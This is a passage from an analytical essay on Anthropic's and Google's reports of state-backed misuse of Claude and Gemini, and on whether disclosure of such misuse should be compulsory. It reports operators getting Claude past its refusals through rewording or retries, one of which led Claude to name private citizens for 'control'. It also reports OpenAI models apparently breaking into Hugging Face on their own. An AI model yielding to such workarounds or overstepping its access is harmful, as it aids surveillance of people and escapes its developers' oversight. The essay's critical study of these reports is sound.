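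A person made each of GTG-20006's targeting decisions, so it was less autonomous than some other operations in the report, in which criminals and a hacktivist left agents to attack several victims for hours or days. Anthropic noted that people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises, and cautioned against confusing autonomy with harm. Autonomy makes an operation faster and cheaper, but the damage also depends on who the victims are and what the attacker takes.

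The report's main Chinese hacking case, GTG-10007, is harder to classify as state-backed. The operators were Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. One of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. They also ran 13 AI agents that gathered public material, including from US military websites, unsupervised and on a fixed schedule. Anthropic called the operation espionage and thought the collection matched state intelligence priorities. But it described no orders or money from the state, one operator was looking for a job in the security industry, and all of the group's hands-on intrusions were against victims in China.

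### Propaganda, procurement and surveillance

Much of the state-backed use in the 2026 report was office work. A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a radio station and to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The people running the operation scored the staff's articles and got Claude's recommendations on whom to keep or dismiss. Claude refused to help label real people as militants for security forces to act against.

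Anthropic linked this person to Politology, an influence unit that it believes Russia's foreign intelligence service controls. The attribution is firmer than the one in March 2025 because outside investigators tipped Anthropic off and independently confirmed who was involved. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), the investigators' own account, reports that OpenAI saw prompts containing Russian comments that seemed to come from a superior, a sign of an organised operation.

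The radio station gave this propaganda a real audience, while most of the influence operations Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The widest reach came through state media that already had listeners and viewers.

A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong who could supply European-made goods, and to write to suppliers without revealing the real customers. In their own briefings, the manager described this as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic found such cases difficult to detect because each request looked like ordinary business.

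In the surveillance cases, operators used Claude in place of analysts, translators and programmers. One operator who knew no Arabic used it to write messages in Syrian dialect and translate the replies while trying to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Anthropic considered the operation aligned with the Chinese government. The case is clearer evidence of uplift than most because the operator could not have held those conversations alone.

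Anthropic's headline claim about a Chinese religious affairs unit, like the one about the North Korean workers, goes further than the evidence it gives. Anthropic wrote in its overview that the unit had once had many teams of analysts and was now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month with AI. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) repeated this. Anthropic's detailed account describes one operator compiling dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures. Anthropic doesn't explain there how it knew the unit's earlier size.

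Claude's refusals were inconsistent. In one Chinese case, it declined to produce a report on suppressing unrest, but after another attempt it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. Two Iranian units, which Anthropic linked with high confidence to paramilitary domestic security bodies, used 16 accounts between them. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it helped with much of their software, including a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected people's identities from social networks. The units also used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

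In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The consultant designed it to monitor about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile operators and to produce a dossier on any phone number, without the court order that Malian law requires for some of those records. The finished platform uses AI models on the agency's own machines. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the design work but left the platform running.

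## What the companies disclose and withhold, and whether disclosure should be required

### Why they say they publish

Google presents its reports as a service to defenders rather than a duty to the public. In January 2025, it wrote that most discussion of attackers' use of AI rested on theoretical research, and that it wanted to show what attackers were actually doing with Gemini. It also hoped to "raise awareness and enable stronger protections for all". In February 2026, it said it aimed to "arm defenders" for the next phase of AI-enabled threats.

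Anthropic started from a similar position. In March 2025 it said it was sharing its findings to protect users, enforce its terms and pass on lessons to others. In August it promised to keep publishing regularly and to be transparent about the threats it found. By September 2026 it believed it had "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". That is a bigger commitment, since it would presumably extend to cases that embarrass the company or teach defenders nothing new. But Anthropic didn't say which misuse the responsibility covers, and it still chose which cases to publish.

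Anthropic also changed how it described its choice of cases, calling the March 2025 cases "representative of broader patterns" but warning that the September 2026 cases weren't typical. Both descriptions may be accurate. But a reader comparing the two reports couldn't tell how much of the shift from bot accounts to espionage with self-repairing tools came from attackers improving and how much from Anthropic picking more striking cases.

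### What each company leaves out

| Item | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Counts groups, not accounts | Counts accounts in some cases |
| Prompts | Mostly percentages without totals | Mostly percentages, or counts of what users produced |
| Users' own words | Short excerpts from some real prompts | Simulated examples in August 2025; some real quotations in September 2026 |
| Victims | Usually a country or sector | Usually a sector or region, sometimes with a count |
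| Attribution evidence | Names known groups, but rarely the signals that identified them | Varies widely by case |
| Indicators of compromise | No list in November 2025; a free collection for registered users in February 2026 | Partners only in 2025; public for many cases in September 2026 |
| How it found the activity | Mostly a general method | Often explained case by case in September 2026 |
| Dates of first misuse and ban | Rarely given | Given in a few cases |
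| Safeguard failures | Some examples, no rates | Some examples, no rates |

The missing totals are the most serious gap. Google reported that APT42 accounted for over 30% of Iranian hacking groups' use of Gemini. Suppose those groups sent 1,000 prompts in one year, 300 of them from APT42, and 5,000 the next year, 1,000 of them from APT42. APT42's share would fall from 30% to 20% even though its use more than tripled. Because the percentage only compares APT42 with other Iranian groups, readers can't tell from it whether misuse is growing, or whether it is rare compared with all use of Gemini.

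To answer those questions, Google would need to publish the number of accounts and prompts it linked to tracked groups over a fixed period, alongside total use. It would also need to say when its methods changed, because a rise might only mean that its analysts had got better at finding this activity. Google can count prompts, since in February 2026 it reported more than 100,000 in a single campaign to copy Gemini's reasoning ability, though it did not attribute that campaign to a state.

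Anthropic gives more counts, but they measure the size of single operations and don't show how common such operations are. For example, one propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and a French advertising agency's network published at least 8,913 articles.

The reports also omit many of the dates outsiders would need to judge how quickly either company catches misuse. The clearest timeline is for GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and reported on two months later. The French agency's fake news sites published telltale near-identical articles on 11 September 2025, but the report that describes them covers activity Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the agency seems to have kept its access for at least eleven weeks after the articles appeared. Google identified PROMPTFLUX, malware that prompted Gemini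 to rewrite its code, in early June 2025 and published its findings in November, but didn't say when the malware first called Gemini or when Google cut it off.

Attribution evidence sometimes comes out only in interviews. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained why the company linked GTG-1002 to China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and its targets suited the Ministry of State Security. The hackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. That schedule would fit almost any office in China, so it is weak evidence of state backing. The overlap in infrastructure is potentially much better evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the details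 outsiders would need to assess it.

Both companies admit that their safeguards sometimes fail. In September 2026 Anthropic described how Claude had recognised a fabricated dossier on a Malaysian politician as material for defamation, but the operator then negotiated milder wording and carried on. The example is useful to other developers, but it doesn't show how often this tactic works. Google's statements can be too general to interpret. In February 2026 it wrote that it had disrupted several groups' campaigns "based on their operational security failures", but it didn't describe any of those failures. It had used almost the same sentence the previous November about the Iranian group that exposed its own server.

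The companies rarely explain what they hold back. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators of compromise privately, but that this was "not something that we wanted to share with the general public", and did not give a reason. He also said he could not reveal all the evidence pointing to China.

The companies may withhold details because attackers could copy a published prompt or change whatever had given them away, and because victims may not want publicity. The August 2025 report may have used simulated examples to avoid exposing users' conversations or supplying working prompts. These are inferences, and none of them explains why a company would withhold a yearly total of the state-backed accounts it had banned.

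### The critics and the replies

Most of the criticism concerns the November 2025 report on GTG-1002, which contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, wrote that it offered no actionable intelligence and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security specialist known as djnn said such a report would normally include details such as domain names, file fingerprints and the attackers' tools, and complained that little of Anthropic's account could be verified. Dan Tentler, cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

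Klein replied that technology firms, research labs and other organisations with information-sharing agreements had received the indicators. This partly answers the complaint, since private sharing helps Anthropic's partners find the attackers. But it leaves out potential victims with no agreement and does not let the public confirm that the campaign happened. If Beaumont is right that existing tools would catch these techniques, withholding the indicators from the public probably hindered verification more than defence.

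The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that Volexity, a security company, had published five weeks earlier about another group believed to be linked to China. Volexity included indicators, but had to infer the group's use of language models from the pace and variety of its campaigns and from some nonsensical decisions. It acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove this. Anthropic could see the hackers using Claude, but gave outsiders no way to check the attacks. A report with both kinds of evidence would be much more convincing than either report.

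Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but still wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the results were. Anthropic had partly answered these questions by estimating how many important decisions people made and admitting that Claude invented some findings. But it hadn't said how often Claude failed, or published the prompts and code samples that Easterly thought would help defenders learn.

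By September 2026 Anthropic had done much to address the complaint about indicators. It had published internet addresses, domains or other traces for many cases, and named the malware that the Russian group GTG-20006 used. The section on GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking operators in Changsha, has no list of such traces. Outsiders had also corroborated parts of two of the Russian cases.

Even when a company publishes indicators, its report covers only a selection of cases. Anthropic wrote that it had disrupted the activity in every case it presented, so the September 2026 report includes only cases its investigators eventually caught. A company can't report misuse it hasn't noticed, but it could say how many cases it left out and how many it learned of only because someone outside the company told it.

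Some critics suspected a commercial or political motive. The security researcher Daniel Card called Anthropic's account "marketing guff", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The report adds that the security news site BleepingComputer got no answer to its requests for technical information. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released open models, so it had an interest too. The GTG-1002 hackers also used a closed model, so the case is weak evidence for restricting open ones.

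Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she wondered why Chinese state hackers would use a US model whose maker was likely to detect them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. That's possible, but many other Chinese groups had used Gemini. Hackers may use American models simply because they work well.

Google's commercial interest is easier to see. Invitations to request a product demonstration appear at the top of its November 2025 report and beside its November 2026 report. A companion post, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), presents the findings and promotes Google AI Threat Defense, which uses Gemini. Mancini quotes GTIG's John Hultquist as saying that "we will have to embrace agentic defense". Google is selling a remedy for the problem it describes, which is a good reason to check its headlines against its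 evidence, but not enough reason to dismiss the findings. Its January 2025 conclusion that AI had not given attackers novel capabilities would have given customers little reason to buy such a remedy, although it did reflect well on Gemini's safeguards.

These disputes would be easier to settle if an independent auditor, bound by confidentiality, could inspect the companies' records. The auditor could compare the published cases with the unpublished ones, or check a figure such as Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work, without exposing victims or detection methods.

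### What the law requires

Three laws come closest to requiring AI companies to report misuse. They were written mainly to address severe accidents and catastrophes, and they don't cover most of the misuse that Google and Anthropic describe.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most computationally expensive models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers:

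- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. For a cyberattack, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight. GTG-1002 doesn't appear to qualify, because people approved the important steps and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions. Phishing emails, propaganda and North Korean job applications are even further from the threshold. A hacker lying to Claude about the purpose of a task doesn't count either, because the law covers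 a model that deceives its developer.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies only 72 hours to report. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it is unlikely to cover routine misuse.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. The Act's code of practice, which Google and Anthropic have both signed, gives providers five days to report an incident in which a model's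 involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach.

GTG-20006 is a plausible candidate because it used Claude in attacks on European governments and defence companies. But the Act's definition refers to an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", and a company could argue that a spy using a working model is neither. A request to translate propaganda or research a target would not normally count unless it led to one of the listed harms.

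Even where these duties apply, they don't guarantee public disclosure. The EU reports go to regulators. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. For ordinary state-backed misuse, companies still largely decide whether to disclose it. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

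More general laws can still create pressure to publish. According to Mancini, California's attorney general sued OpenAI after its models broke into the technology company Hugging Face in July 2026, accusing OpenAI of failing to be transparent and of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI responded by pointing to its technical report on the incident. The case involved models acting on their own, not foreign spies, but it suggests that a published account can also help a company's legal defense.

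### Should disclosure be compulsory?

*Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* (2023), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made an early case for publishing figures. It argued that debate about the harms of AI lacked data that companies already held, and pointed to social media companies' reports on harmful content as a model. The argument applies well to state-backed misuse. If every large developer had to publish the same counts over the same period, outsiders could begin to see whether misuse was growing and which companies were finding it. A legal duty would also remove an unfair advantage from companies that say nothing. Google and Anthropic now attract headlines about spies using their products, which can make a rival that never looks for spies appear safer.

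A reporting rule would not entirely solve that last problem, because a company that must report every case it finds has a reason to find fewer, so the rule would need some minimum standard for investigation. By publishing case reports, a company could also warn attackers, identify victims or accuse an innocent user of working for a foreign government. These dangers are serious for detailed accounts but much smaller for totals published after a delay of a few months.

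Confidential reporting avoids many of the drawbacks of public disclosure. In 2025, a working group appointed by California's governor recommended requiring developers to report certain harmful events to the government, starting with a narrow set. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which takes this approach for the most serious incidents. The best argument for extending the requirement to state-backed misuse is that attackers use several companies' models, so no single provider can see all of their work. A government agency could combine the companies' evidence with its own intelligence and warn victims privately.

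But the public would have to trust both the company and the agency. Routine reporting would also give officials access to some users' private conversations, including those of people investigators had wrongly suspected. It also isn't obvious which government should receive the evidence. Anthropic's September 2026 cases include a surveillance platform built for Mali's intelligence service. The people who most needed a warning were Malian phone users, whom their own government was preparing to monitor.

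Google's and Anthropic's practice is the best evidence for voluntary publication. They have described unfinished malware, employment contracts that demanded political loyalty and other cases that no reporting threshold would have caught. They can also publish while an idea is still new, without waiting to establish that it caused serious harm. A broad legal duty to disclose might encourage companies to have lawyers write the minimum and to volunteer nothing more. LeCun's accusation of regulatory capture is another reason for caution, since lawmakers could base rules on evidence selected by companies with a stake in those rules.

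Voluntary disclosure is weak because a company can stop publishing, or change what it counts, whenever this suits it. Microsoft cofounder Bill Gates made a similar point about AI regulation in general, telling NBC News in September 2026 that self-moderation by technology companies was not enough.

Requiring companies to publish totals is therefore easier to justify than requiring them to publish case studies. Totals would fill the largest gap in the current reports at little risk to investigations. Companies could share sensitive evidence with defenders and, in serious cases, with governments, and could still choose whether to publish individual cases. The hardest part would be agreeing on what to count. A group that opens accounts but never sends a prompt shouldn't count as much as one that relies on a model throughout a long campaign.
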